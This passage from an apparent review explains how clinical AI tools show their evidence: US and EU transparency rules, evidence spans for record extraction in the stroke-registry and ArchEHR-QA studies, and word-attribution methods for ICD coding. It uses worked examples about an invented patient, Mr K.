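Hospitals that want the same information can still demand it in their contracts. FDA's recommendations under Criterion 4 overlap with the old attributes, so developers who rely on that exemption still have a reason to publish much of the same material. But a developer who believes its software meets all four criteria does not have to submit it to FDA first, so the agency may never review what the developer discloses.

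### The European AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance.

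Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, such as hospitals ("deployers"), to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" leave it uncertain whether a system with no such ability breaks the rule.

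Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. FDA responds to the same bias by denying the exemption to tools for urgent decisions, whereas the Act permits such tools and requires a design that supports the people overseeing them. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

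Article 86 goes further and gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer, such as a hospital or public body, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but need not describe how the model arrived at its output.

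Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains the Act's only individual right to an explanation, and it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. It does not cover diagnostic tools that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices, so it excludes most of the software that helps doctors diagnose patients.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amending regulation of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. In practice it probably has to wait too, since it depends on a system being classified as high-risk. The duties for medical devices may also change before they begin. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the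 Act's Annex I where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

### Three outputs about Mr K.

The same note can produce outputs that fall under quite different rules.

| Output | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A medication list showing metformin as discontinued | Probably exempt from device regulation | High-risk duties only if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
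| A billing code for heart failure | Exempt as administrative software | Probably no high-risk duties |
| Heart failure as a suggested diagnosis | Exempt if it meets all four criteria; otherwise a device | High-risk duties from August 2028 |

It is unclear whether software that produces a medication list only displays the record or also interprets it. FDA does not count software that only displays or prints medical information as decision support. A language model that turns "Metformin stopped in March" into "discontinued" does a little more than display the record. The list resembles the patient summaries that FDA gives as examples under Criterion 3, so if it counts as decision support, the developer must then meet Criterion 4. European guidance on medical software similarly excludes simple search from device law, but not software that interprets records, for example to identify medical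 findings. Extraction by a language model could fall into either category.

Neither set of rules expressly requires a link from each drug to the sentence it came from, although Mr K.'s doctor needs that link most. Adding one would be a sensible way to help meet Criterion 4. A developer could comply with much of the guidance by publishing a careful description of the system, but that would not help the doctor notice the list's error about metformin.

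Billing codes carry the fewest regulatory duties. Section 520(o)(1)(A) of the US statute separately excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including the processing of billing information, from the definition of a device. In the EU, billing is not a medical purpose, and a tool that only proposes codes does not decide who is eligible for care or set insurance premiums. Coders must still follow the coding rules, which have their own evidence requirements.

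The coding tool's legal status is less certain if its codes are reused for another purpose. For example, the software might code Mr K.'s suspected heart failure as confirmed, and a treatment tool might then read that code from his list of conditions. Under both legal systems, whether software is regulated as a device depends largely on the developer's intended purpose, so the coding tool may stay outside device law even though its error now affects treatment. An insurer that used such codes to price health cover would be operating a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the status of the coding tool that supplied them is unclear.

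Whether FDA treats software that suggests a diagnosis as a device depends on how the software presents the diagnosis and where the doctor uses it. FDA would not class a tool as a device if it gave her a list of possible explanations for Mr K.'s breathlessness, the findings behind each, and a notice that the BNP result was missing. A tool that returned only "heart failure" would be less likely to qualify, because FDA allows a single diagnosis on the assumption that the alternatives are highly improbable. The same software would be a device if an emergency department used it to decide whether he needed immediate treatment.

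In the EU, an outside body must generally assess software that informs diagnostic decisions, so this tool would be high-risk from August 2028. The hospital where Mr K.'s doctor works would then be entitled to instructions that help it interpret the output. Mr K. would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the diagnosis unless the tool also fell under Annex III, as an emergency triage system would.

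## Facts taken from a patient's record or a study report

Mr K.'s doctor asks a system which diabetes drug he takes now, and it answers "metformin". If it also shows her the sentence "Metformin stopped in March after eGFR fell to 28", she can see that the answer is wrong.

A clinician can check most facts taken from a record by reading the sentence that supports them. Without that sentence, she has to look for the fact herself, and *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* points out that someone who must search the whole report to verify each answer could just as well answer the questions herself. The evidence span is therefore usually the right explanation to show, provided it contains enough of the text.

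### When one sentence is not enough

The shortest span that mentions the drug, "Metformin", is a genuine quotation but appears to support the wrong answer, so the quoted text must also include "stopped".

Negation and family history cause the same problem. Suppose Mr K.'s older notes contain the lines "Declined insulin" and "Mother on gliclazide", another diabetes drug. A system that quotes only the drug names could give his doctor two more wrong answers, each with a real quotation. Showing the full sentence usually prevents this, but clinical notes are often lists. If "gliclazide" is on its own line under the heading "Family history", the line is misleading without the heading, which may be half a page up.

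Notes in a patient's record can also conflict. Suppose a clinic letter from February lists "metformin 500 mg twice daily" for Mr K, a later note says the drug was stopped because of his kidneys, and a discharge letter from June lists the same dose again. A doctor may have restarted the drug after his kidneys recovered, or someone may have copied the February list without checking it. If a system quotes only the latest entry, its answer is grounded in the record but may still be wrong. The clinician needs all three passages with their dates, and she may have to ask Mr K.

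Some values do not appear in the text. The English reports in the stroke study gave the patient's date of birth but not his age, so a reader has to calculate his age from the dates of birth and admission, and needs to see both dates to check it. Units also caused errors. The registry wanted cholesterol in mmol/L, but most reports outside Bulgaria used mg/dL. Only 46% of the Polish annotators converted the figures, and the annotators for the remaining languages converted none. A cholesterol of 200 mg/dL is about 5.2 mmol/L, so a correctly quoted "200" can put a value in the registry that is far too high. The quotation helps a reviewer notice the error only if it includes the unit.

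### How a system returns a value with its span

The stroke researchers divided the work between two models. The first only locates text. Software splits the report into chunks of 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 32 tokens so that a short phrase at a boundary stays whole in one of them. The model estimates how likely each token in a chunk is to start the evidence and how likely it is to end it. The software then scores a phrase by multiplying the start probability of its first token by the end probability of its last. If "Metformin" has a start probability of 0.8 and "March" an end probability of 0.7, "Metformin stopped in March" scores 0.56.

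A marker at the beginning of the chunk stands for "no evidence here" and is scored the same way. If the phrase scores higher than the marker, the software stores the phrase, masks it and runs the model again, repeating this until the marker scores higher. It then merges spans that touch or overlap. The second model receives the question, the collected spans and the answers the form allows, and chooses one of those answers. For Mr K., it might turn "Metformin stopped in March" into "metformin: discontinued".

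A model that only picks positions in the report cannot invent a quotation, but a generative model writes its quotations word by word and can produce one that no doctor wrote. Software can catch this with string matching, which searches the note for the exact words. It would reject an answer that quoted "Metformin replaced by gliclazide" if that phrase were not in the note. Some designers instead ask the model for a sentence number, and the software displays that sentence.

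String matching only establishes that the quoted words are in the note, not that they support the claim. "Metformin" would pass as support for "takes metformin now" even if the patient had stopped taking it. "MI at 60" would pass as evidence that Mr K. has had a heart attack even if it referred to his father. Someone has to read the full sentence to catch such errors. A second model can do a first check, but it may misread the sentence in the same way.

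### Citing the record in ArchEHR-QA

ArchEHR-QA is a shared task, a competition in which research teams test their systems on the same data. It ran in 2025 and 2026. The systems answer patients' questions about their own hospital care, such as why a doctor chose a procedure over medication. Each case contains the patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it, and an excerpt from the hospital notes with numbered sentences. In 2025, each system had to write an answer of up to 75 words and cite the sentences that supported it.

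In one of the organisers' examples, the answer cites a real sentence for a claim that the sentence doesn't support. A relative asks why surgeons performed an emergency operation. The first sentence of the note records that the patient came to the hospital for repair of a ruptured aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that had burst. The example answer cites this sentence for the claim that the rupture caused the aneurysm, which reverses cause and effect. The sentence exists and is relevant, so the citation would pass an automatic check.

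*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) explains the scoring. Annotators labelled every sentence in the excerpts as essential, supplementary or not relevant. Under the strict score, precision (P) is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall (R) is the share of essential sentences that the system cited. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

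Soni and colleagues include a sample answer about ERCP, a procedure for examining and clearing the bile ducts. The essential sentences are 1, 5, 6 and 7, and the answer cites 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two sentences appear in both lists of four, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%. The answer cites sentence 3 for the claim that drugs such as an antibiotic could not clear the stones on their own, but sentence 3 records only that pus was draining from the duct and that the patient should stay on the antibiotic.

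In 2025, 29 teams submitted 75 systems to the ArchEHR-QA competition. The organisers split the 2026 competition into subtasks, including one for choosing the evidence and another for linking a finished answer to its sources. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) report the leading 2026 scores in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*.

| Task | Best system | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
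| 2025: write an answer and cite the essential sentences | LAMAR | 49.6% | 72.0% | 58.8% |
| 2026: choose the essential sentences | Neural1.5 | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% |
| 2026: link each sentence of a clinician's answer to its source | BIT.UA-AAUBS | 88.0% | 75.9% | 81.5% (single F1 score) |

The best system for choosing evidence in 2026 missed about a third of the essential sentences. Its errors partly reflect disagreement about which sentences are essential. If supplementary sentences also count, its precision rises from 60.2% to 77.8%, though more than a fifth of the sentences it chose were still irrelevant. In 2025, the organisers revised their labels after the competition, and one team's strict F1 fell from 60.5% to 50.1% although its system had not changed.

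These tests were also easier than searching a real record. In 2025, the organisers chose excerpts relevant to the question, with an average length of 26 sentences. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 dataset contained 167 cases, but only 47 tested the choice of evidence, so the small gaps between the leading teams mean little.

Systems were better at linking a finished answer to its sources than at choosing evidence for a question, although clinicians had written those answers and the linking test used more cases. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) tried to exploit this difference with a system that first writes candidate answers and then decides which sentences those answers need. It came third for choosing evidence, with an F1 of 62.9%. The winning system, by Majeedi and colleagues, classified the sentences directly and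 used an older model, so the competition does not show whether answering first helps. Answering first also carries a risk, because if the candidate answer is "metformin", the system may collect passages that list the drug and miss the one that records that it was stopped.

Arvan and colleagues' results also show that a formal check proves little. Their software checked each answer's length, format and citations, and sent faulty answers back to the model with the error named. Only 64.3% of the test answers passed at the first attempt, but all had passed by the fifth. Nearly all the faults were in length, and none were in citations. Yet about a quarter of the sentences that the team's system chose as evidence were irrelevant, according to the annotators' labels.

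In its instructions for the linking task, the team warned the model about four common errors: citing background sentences instead of the one that states the fact, leaving out a source that two claims share, citing a heading or a checklist, and citing a sentence for a conclusion that no single sentence states, such as "Mr K. takes no diabetes drug".

### Written reasons in place of quotations

A system could also give a written reason for each fact it extracts. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* tested this on six English and Chinese datasets covering entities, relations, clinical events and disease codes. The preprint is from January 2026, but it tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, so the model's accuracy is of historical interest. Under strict scoring, an extracted fact counted as correct only if every part of it was right. The model's F1 ranged from 9.9% for relations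 to 39.8% on one of the entity datasets, while specialised models scored between 60.1% and 84.9% on the same datasets.

The evaluation of the explanations is more useful today. Experts judged ChatGPT's reasons for 200 randomly chosen texts from each dataset and found the overall explanation reasonable for 76% to 81% of the texts. They accepted 88% to 95% of the explanations for individual facts, but the researchers included only facts that ChatGPT had extracted correctly.

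Mr K.'s doctor does not know in advance which facts are correct, and she wants the explanation to help her find out. For that, she also needs to know how often a wrong fact comes with a reasonable explanation. Let *p* be the share of extracted facts that are correct, *r* the share of correct facts with a reasonable explanation, and *w* the share of wrong facts with one. The probability that a fact with a reasonable explanation is correct is then

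*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

On the relation dataset, *r* was 95%. If precision was close to the F1 score, *p* was about 10%. If wrong facts came with reasonable explanations as often as correct ones, *w* would also be 95%, and a fact with a reasonable explanation would have a 10% chance of being correct, the same as any other fact. If *w* were only 20%, the chance would rise to about 35%. The researchers did not measure *w*, so the doctor cannot tell from the 95% how far to trust a reasonable explanation.

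Their figures for whole texts suggest that *w* was high. On the same dataset, the experts found 79% of the overall explanations reasonable, but ChatGPT's F1 was 9.9%, which means it got most of the relations wrong or missed them. The experts must have accepted many explanations of outputs that contained errors. They also judged 91% to 96% of the explanations "faithful", which in this study means true to the input text. An explanation can therefore describe the text correctly and still accompany a wrong extraction.

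ChatGPT's stated confidence was no better for identifying errors. On ShARe13, a dataset of clinical notes, it averaged 81.4 for correct facts and 81.1 for wrong ones. On CADEC, another dataset, it averaged 79.8 for correct facts and 80.1 for wrong ones. A quotation at least lets the doctor compare the fact with the text. A short reason can still help if it accompanies the quotation, for example when a trial screener doesn't know that metformin is a diabetes drug.

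### A registry of stroke care

The largest of these tests of evidence spans comes from the stroke study. Hospitals in many countries send data to the Registry of Stroke Care Quality, whose form has 238 questions about a patient's history, treatment and recovery. Clinicians fill it in by hand from discharge summaries. The researchers collected 1,596 summaries in six languages, and clinicians marked the answers and the words that supported them. The summaries averaged more than 2,000 words, and the evidence for an answer, where there was any, averaged about four.

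For 64% of the question-and-report pairs, the clinicians recorded an answer but could not mark any supporting text. The answer might be a default value, or the clinician might have inferred it from the context. The researchers trained separate evidence models for five of the languages and reported results for questions with and without evidence.

| Measure | With evidence in the report | Without evidence | All questions |
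|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the evidence (F1) | 62% | nearly 100% | 85% |
| Choosing the answer from the clinicians' spans (accuracy) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Whole system (accuracy) | 77% | 95% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B reading the whole report (accuracy) | 75% | 81% | 79% |

The overall F1 of 85% overstates how well the system found evidence, because most questions had no evidence in the report and the system scored 100% on those for returning nothing. When there was evidence, it found exactly the right text only 45% of the time. Exact match is a harsh measure, since one extra character counts as a failure, but the F1 for these questions, which gives credit for partial overlap, was still low at 62%.

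The second model answered correctly 94% of the time when given the clinicians' spans, so most of the system's errors on these questions came from the search for evidence. A reviewer who corrects the spans would therefore prevent most of the wrong answers, if she notices what is missing.

gpt-oss-120B, a large general model that received no training for this task and returned no spans, did almost as well on questions with evidence. In Polish it did better, at 72% against 64%. The specialised system's main advantage was on questions without evidence, where training had taught it the usual answers. Spans make answers easier to check, but these results give little reason to think that they make the answers more accurate.

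It is also unclear how much time they save. The researchers report that the system cut clinicians' annotation effort by about 25%, but they describe this as a preliminary internal measurement and call for proper timing studies. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. When two clinicians independently processed ten reports, their answers matched on 92.1% of the 443 questions both answered. For another 139 questions, only one of them thought the question was relevant enough to answer.

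Accuracy can also fall sharply in a new setting. When the researchers trained their best evidence model only on reports in other languages, its F1 dropped from 85% to 63%. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with older medical models trained on public datasets. On 200 notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital, the models' F1 for extracting medical concepts was at least 15% lower than on the public data, and training on local notes recovered much of the loss. ChatGPT, however, did better on the Pakistani notes. A hospital should therefore measure the error rate on its own records, and the spans make that easier because staff can check a sample of answers quickly.

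### When the answer is "not documented"

Based on the original note alone, the correct answer to the doctor's question is that the note documents no current diabetes drug. The sentence about metformin shows that Mr K. stopped one drug, but no sentence in the note can show that nobody prescribed another. Quoting the whole note would show only that it doesn't mention one.

A field can also be blank because the drug is in a document that the system did not search or a passage that it missed, or because the model failed to answer. In Arvan and colleagues' experiments, content filters returned nothing for eleven cases, and the model refused to answer eight others because of their sensitive clinical content. Software that recorded those failures as "not documented" would report a technical fault as a finding about the patient.

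When the system finds no current diabetes drug in a patient's record, it can show his doctor the documents it searched, with their dates, and the closest passages, instead of a single span. She learns much more from "No current diabetes drug found in two letters and one note; metformin stopped in March" than from an empty field. She can see that the search did not include, say, the pharmacy's dispensing record, and look there herself.

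A clinician also needs to know how often the system misses facts that are in the record, which she can learn only from testing. Suppose the system finds a documented diabetes drug 80% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If 40 of 100 patients have such a drug on record, it leaves 68 fields blank, 60 of them correctly and 8 because it missed the drug, so about 12% of the blanks are wrong. If 80 of the 100 patients have one on record, it leaves 36 fields blank, and 16 of those, or about 44%, are wrong. A blank is therefore much less reliable in a diabetes clinic than in a general clinic, and an explanation of an individual blank would not reveal the difference.

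This problem remains even though the stroke system is 95% accurate on questions without evidence. That accuracy means the system usually gives the answer a clinician would enter when the report contains no evidence, and that answer may be a default. If the default for "Does the patient take a blood thinner?" is "no", the registry will record "no" both for patients who take none and for patients whose blood thinner nobody wrote down. When the first model misses a line about the drug, the second receives no evidence and may well give the default too.

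The researchers argue that isolated errors do little harm in a registry, because it measures the quality of care across many patients and random errors tend to cancel out. They accept that systematic errors would not cancel out. Errors that turn missed evidence into default answers are systematic, because they all bias the results in the same direction. The system's accuracy on questions with evidence also ranged from 64% in Polish to 88% in Greek, so if nobody reviewed its answers, an apparent difference in stroke care between Poland and Greece might partly reflect this difference in accuracy.

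ArchEHR-QA gives little evidence on how well systems report that information is missing. The organisers warned in 2025 that the notes might not fully answer a question, but under their rules the scoring could ignore answer sentences that had no support in the note. Teams therefore had little to gain from making their systems recognise missing information.

### Figures from study reports

Someone writing a systematic review also needs the source of each extracted fact. The source is often a table, and a number quoted from a table needs its row and column headings to show what it refers to. Suppose a trial of a heart failure drug randomised 412 patients and analysed 397. A system that wrongly enters 397 as the number randomised can still quote that number accurately from the report.

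Mislabeling a number can do more damage than copying it incorrectly. Trial reports give either the standard deviation, which measures the spread between patients, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in a group of 100 it is ten times smaller. Reviews commonly weight each study by the inverse of the squared standard error. If a system records the standard error as the standard deviation, the review software divides it by ten again, and the study gets 100 times the weight it should. The extracted number still matches the report, so the reviewer has to see the column heading or footnote that identifies it to catch the error.

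Study reports, like Mr K.'s letters, can also contain contradictions, such as different figures in the abstract and the results table. The system should show both passages, because the reviewer may need to ask the trial's authors which figure is correct. If the system calculated a value, such as a number of patients from a percentage, she needs the original figures and the formula.

Review teams often have two people extract the same data independently and then compare their results. If both start from the same model's suggestions, they may accept the same error, and their agreement no longer shows that the figure is right. A team can avoid this by having one person extract the data without seeing the model's output. Neither the stroke study nor ArchEHR-QA tested extraction from trial reports, so a team cannot use their error rates to decide whether it is safe to skip the independent extraction.

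An answer of "not reported" needs the same care as "not documented". If a system finds no account of how a trial concealed which treatment the next patient would get, the information may be in the supplement, the protocol or an earlier article about the same trial. Before she marks the trial down for the omission, the reviewer needs a list of the documents the system searched.

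## Medical codes and the words that led to them

Insurers use diagnosis codes to decide what to pay a hospital, so a coder may have to show an auditor the documentation that supports each code. Most codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The current American version for diagnoses, ICD-10-CM, has about 69,000 codes.

The auditor checks whether the record supports the code under the coding rules, which is a narrower question than whether the patient has the disease. Mr K. may well have heart failure, but a coder who adds the code before the rules allow it has made an error, even if the BNP result later confirms the diagnosis.

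### What counts as support for a code

*From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that coders may use only diagnoses and clinical facts that doctors have already documented, and may not draw their own diagnostic conclusions. According to *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), American coders take diagnoses from notes that an authorised provider wrote after seeing the patient face to face, such as progress notes and consultations, but not from nursing notes. Only a procedure or operative note can support a procedure code.

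Mr K.'s eGFR of 28 is in the range for stage 4 chronic kidney disease. A model trained on past records will probably have learned to associate low values with the code for that disease. But doctors call the disease chronic only when it has lasted at least three months, and the note gives a single value. Even with a series of low values, the coder could not make the diagnosis herself. She can ask the doctor what the result means, and code the disease if the doctor records it.

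"?early heart failure" names a disease, but for outpatient visits, American coders do not code a diagnosis that the doctor describes as suspected or questionable. They would code Mr K.'s breathlessness instead. For hospital inpatients, if the doctor still considers heart failure probable at discharge, the coder codes it as if it were confirmed. The same words can therefore support the code for an inpatient but not for an outpatient, and the coder cannot tell from the highlighting which rule applies.

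The father's heart attack supports a code for a family history of heart disease, but the mention of metformin does not support a code for diabetes, because no doctor has recorded that diagnosis in the note.

To defend a code, the coder needs the full phrase and the type, author and setting of the note it came from. Most research on explainable coding has instead examined how much each word contributed to the model's output.

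### Four ways to score words

In this invented example, a model reads only the three words "?early heart failure" and estimates the probability that the heart failure code applies. The model gives 0.10 for "heart" alone, 0.20 for "failure" alone and 0.90 for "heart failure". Adding "?early" lowers the 0.90 to 0.60 but doesn't change the other outputs. The output is 0 with no words or with "?early" alone.

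Attention weights come from inside the model. At each position *n* in the text, the model holds a list of numbers **h**ₙ that represents the words there. For each code it has also learned a list **u**, which acts as a search pattern. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, **u**·**h**ₙ, which is high where the text fits the pattern. The model turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

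αₙ = exp(**u**·**h**ₙ) / Σₘ exp(**u**·**h**ₘ)

If the three words score 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The model averages the lists **h**ₙ using these weights and calculates the probability of the code from that average. Using the weights as an explanation takes no extra computation, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. But a weight is never negative, so it cannot show that "?early" counted against the code. Each list usually also contains information about neighbouring words, so a high weight on "failure" may partly reflect the word before it.

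Gradient-based scores measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The model represents word *i* as a list of numbers **x**ᵢ, and the gradient ∂*f*/∂**x**ᵢ gives the rate at which the output *f* changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. A common method, Input×Gradient, multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙) and takes the length of the result as the word's score:

gᵢ = ‖**x**ᵢ ⊙ ∂*f*/∂**x**ᵢ‖

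The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so this score is never negative either. It is quick to compute, but it measures the effect of tiny changes, and a model may respond quite differently when the whole word is removed.

LIME deletes words at random, records the output for each shortened text, and fits a simple formula to the results. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if word *i* is still in the text and 0 if it is not. LIME chooses the weights *w* that minimise

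Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − (*w*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)]²

where the outer sum covers all the shortened texts and π(*z*) gives more influence to those closest to the original. LIME also limits how many words the formula may use, to keep it readable. The weight *w*ᵢ is the word's score.

Three words give eight possible versions of the text. If LIME used all eight and gave them equal influence, the scores would be −0.075 for "?early", 0.325 for "heart" and 0.425 for "failure", with *w*₀ at −0.075. This formula predicts about 0.68 for "heart failure" without "?early", but the model gives 0.90. The formula adds a separate score for each word, so it cannot represent a word that matters only in combination with others. *Explainability of Large Language Models* warns generally that an explanation from such a substitute model may not truthfully explain the original.

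SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a method for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the members of a team. Here the words are the team and the model's output is the payoff. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Change from "?early" | Change from "heart" | Change from "failure" |
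|---|---|---|---|
| ?early, heart, failure | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| ?early, failure, heart | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| heart, ?early, failure | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| heart, failure, ?early | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| failure, ?early, heart | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| failure, heart, ?early | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **−0.10** | **0.30** | **0.40** |

For a text of *n* words, the formula is

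φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those words arrive before word *i*.

The three values add up to 0.60, which is the difference between the model's output for the full phrase (0.60) and its output for no words (0). They also correctly show that "?early" lowered the estimate. But if the model assigns every code with a probability above 0.5, it will still assign heart failure, and the coder must reject that code under the outpatient rule, even though the explanation is faithful.

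Exact Shapley values also require an output for every combination of words. Three words have 8 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. A discharge summary may have 2,000 words, so SHAP works from a sample of combinations. Even with sampling, *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME and KernelSHAP, a common form of SHAP, as too demanding for ICD coding, where researchers mostly use attention and gradients.

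### Testing an explanation by deleting words

To test whether highlighted words really affected the output, researchers delete text and run the model again. Let *x* be the full text and *r* the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highlighted words are removed. A large change suggests that those words mattered, so higher scores are better. Sufficiency measures how much the output changes when only the highlighted words are kept. A small change suggests that they were enough on their own, so lower scores are better, even though the name implies the opposite.

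Suppose the system highlights "heart failure" in the invented example. Comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0 = 0.60, the highest possible value. Sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, because the model is more confident without "?early" than with it. The highlight does very well on both tests, yet it omits "?early", the word the coder most needs to see. A system could also pass both tests by highlighting the entire note, so comparisons make sense only between highlights of similar length.

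*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) applied the tests to three coding models that use attention, and measured how much their precision fell across many records instead of following one output. One of the three, PLM-ICD, builds on a language model pre-trained on medical text. The 200 tokens with the highest attention weights evidently held much of the information PLM-ICD needed. When it could read only those tokens, 11–16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set.

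But when the researchers removed the highest-weighted tokens and kept the rest, PLM-ICD's precision fell less than that of another model, LAAT. Li and colleagues think pre-training helped PLM-ICD use the remaining text. Hospital notes are repetitive, so a model that loses one mention of high blood pressure can often find another. Low comprehensiveness may therefore mean that the record contains plenty of support for the code, which is good for a coder.

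The other common test measures plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with evidence that people have marked. If a model relies on a misleading clue, such as a drug name, a faithful explanation may have no overlap with the human evidence. For a coder checking one code, overlap is the more useful test, as long as the people marked enough text. A developer who wants to know why the model keeps adding a wrong code needs the deletion tests.

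### CAML and the physician's ratings

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) presents CAML, the best-known early model that predicts medical codes with explanations. The model was trained on 47,724 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one American hospital. CAML calculates a separate set of attention weights for each of 8,922 codes, because the words that matter for pneumonia differ from those that matter for a fracture. On average, 71% of its eight most confident codes for each summary were correct.

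To evaluate the explanations, the researchers extracted the four-word phrase with the most weight for each of 100 predicted codes, plus five words on either side. They did the same with three other methods. A physician, who did not know which method had produced which snippet, chose those that adequately explained the code.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
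| Matching words to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression, a simple word-weighting model | 41 | 18 |
| Similar neural network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML did no better overall than a search for words that resemble the code's title. The comparison favored the search somewhat, because the researchers left out the roughly 12% of all pairs of summaries and codes in which it found no matching word. Still, a coding department could build such a search without a neural network, and a coder would immediately understand why it had chosen a phrase.

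One of the published examples concerns systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. CAML picked a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not find informative. Logistic regression picked "systolic dysfunction with ef of seen on recent echo", which the physician rated highly informative. "EF" is the ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Its value is missing because the researchers' software had deleted every token without letters. The same step would turn Mr K.'s "eGFR fell to 28" into "eGFR fell to". CAML could still learn that the phrase goes with kidney disease, but it would never receive the 28, so no explanation could show how it had used that number.

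CAML also became an example in a wider dispute about attention, summarised in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021). Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention can misrepresent a model's reasoning. *Surpassing GPT-4 Medical Coding with a Two-Stage Approach* (Yang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes some of the evidence: different attention weights could produce identical predictions, and the weights sometimes stayed the same when a change in the text altered the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention-based explanations are often plausible even when they are not faithful. The physician's ratings of CAML measured only plausibility, so they cannot settle the dispute.

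By 2022, some systems were claimed to code more accurately than people. But Kim and Deng (2022) concluded in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* that using such a system with the explanation methods of the time still required a professional coder's expertise. The accuracy claim also needs some caution because the human coders in the comparison worked in a "primitive" web interface, according to *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022).

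### Evidence marked by professional coders

Asking a physician to rate snippets is slow, and researchers have to repeat it for every new model. Cheng and colleagues therefore created MDACE, a public dataset in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code in part of MIMIC-III. One team coded 302 hospital stays as inpatient coders do, marking only enough evidence to justify each code, and marked 3,934 spans. The other team coded the professional fees for 52 of those stays, tried to mark all the evidence for each code, and marked 5,563 spans.

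Two coders from each team independently marked the same three charts. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.53 for inpatient coding and 0.24 for professional fees. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.97 and 0.96. Some of the disagreement was harmless, such as when two coders marked the same fact in different places. A system that marked the fact in a third place would lose points, so Cheng and colleagues also scored the evidence without regard to position.

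| Method, tested on inpatient discharge summaries | F1, exact position | F1, any position |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 21.4% | 28.5% |
| EffectiveCAN's attention | 36.2% | 47.7% |
| EffectiveCAN's attention, trained on the marked evidence | 43.0% | 56.8% |

EffectiveCAN is a later model of the same general type. Training its attention on the coders' evidence helped, but mostly with short phrases. In a sample, it exactly matched 30 of 33 single-word spans but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it marked "compartment" where the coder had marked "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". The code may depend on the missing words, since ICD-10-CM often has separate codes for left and right.

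The coders' own spans were short too, averaging about two tokens. Sometimes the coders marked only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions". Beckh and colleagues found a span for past smoking that read only "in the distant past" and didn't mention smoking. In Mr K.'s note, a system trained on such spans might well mark "heart failure" and leave out the question mark.

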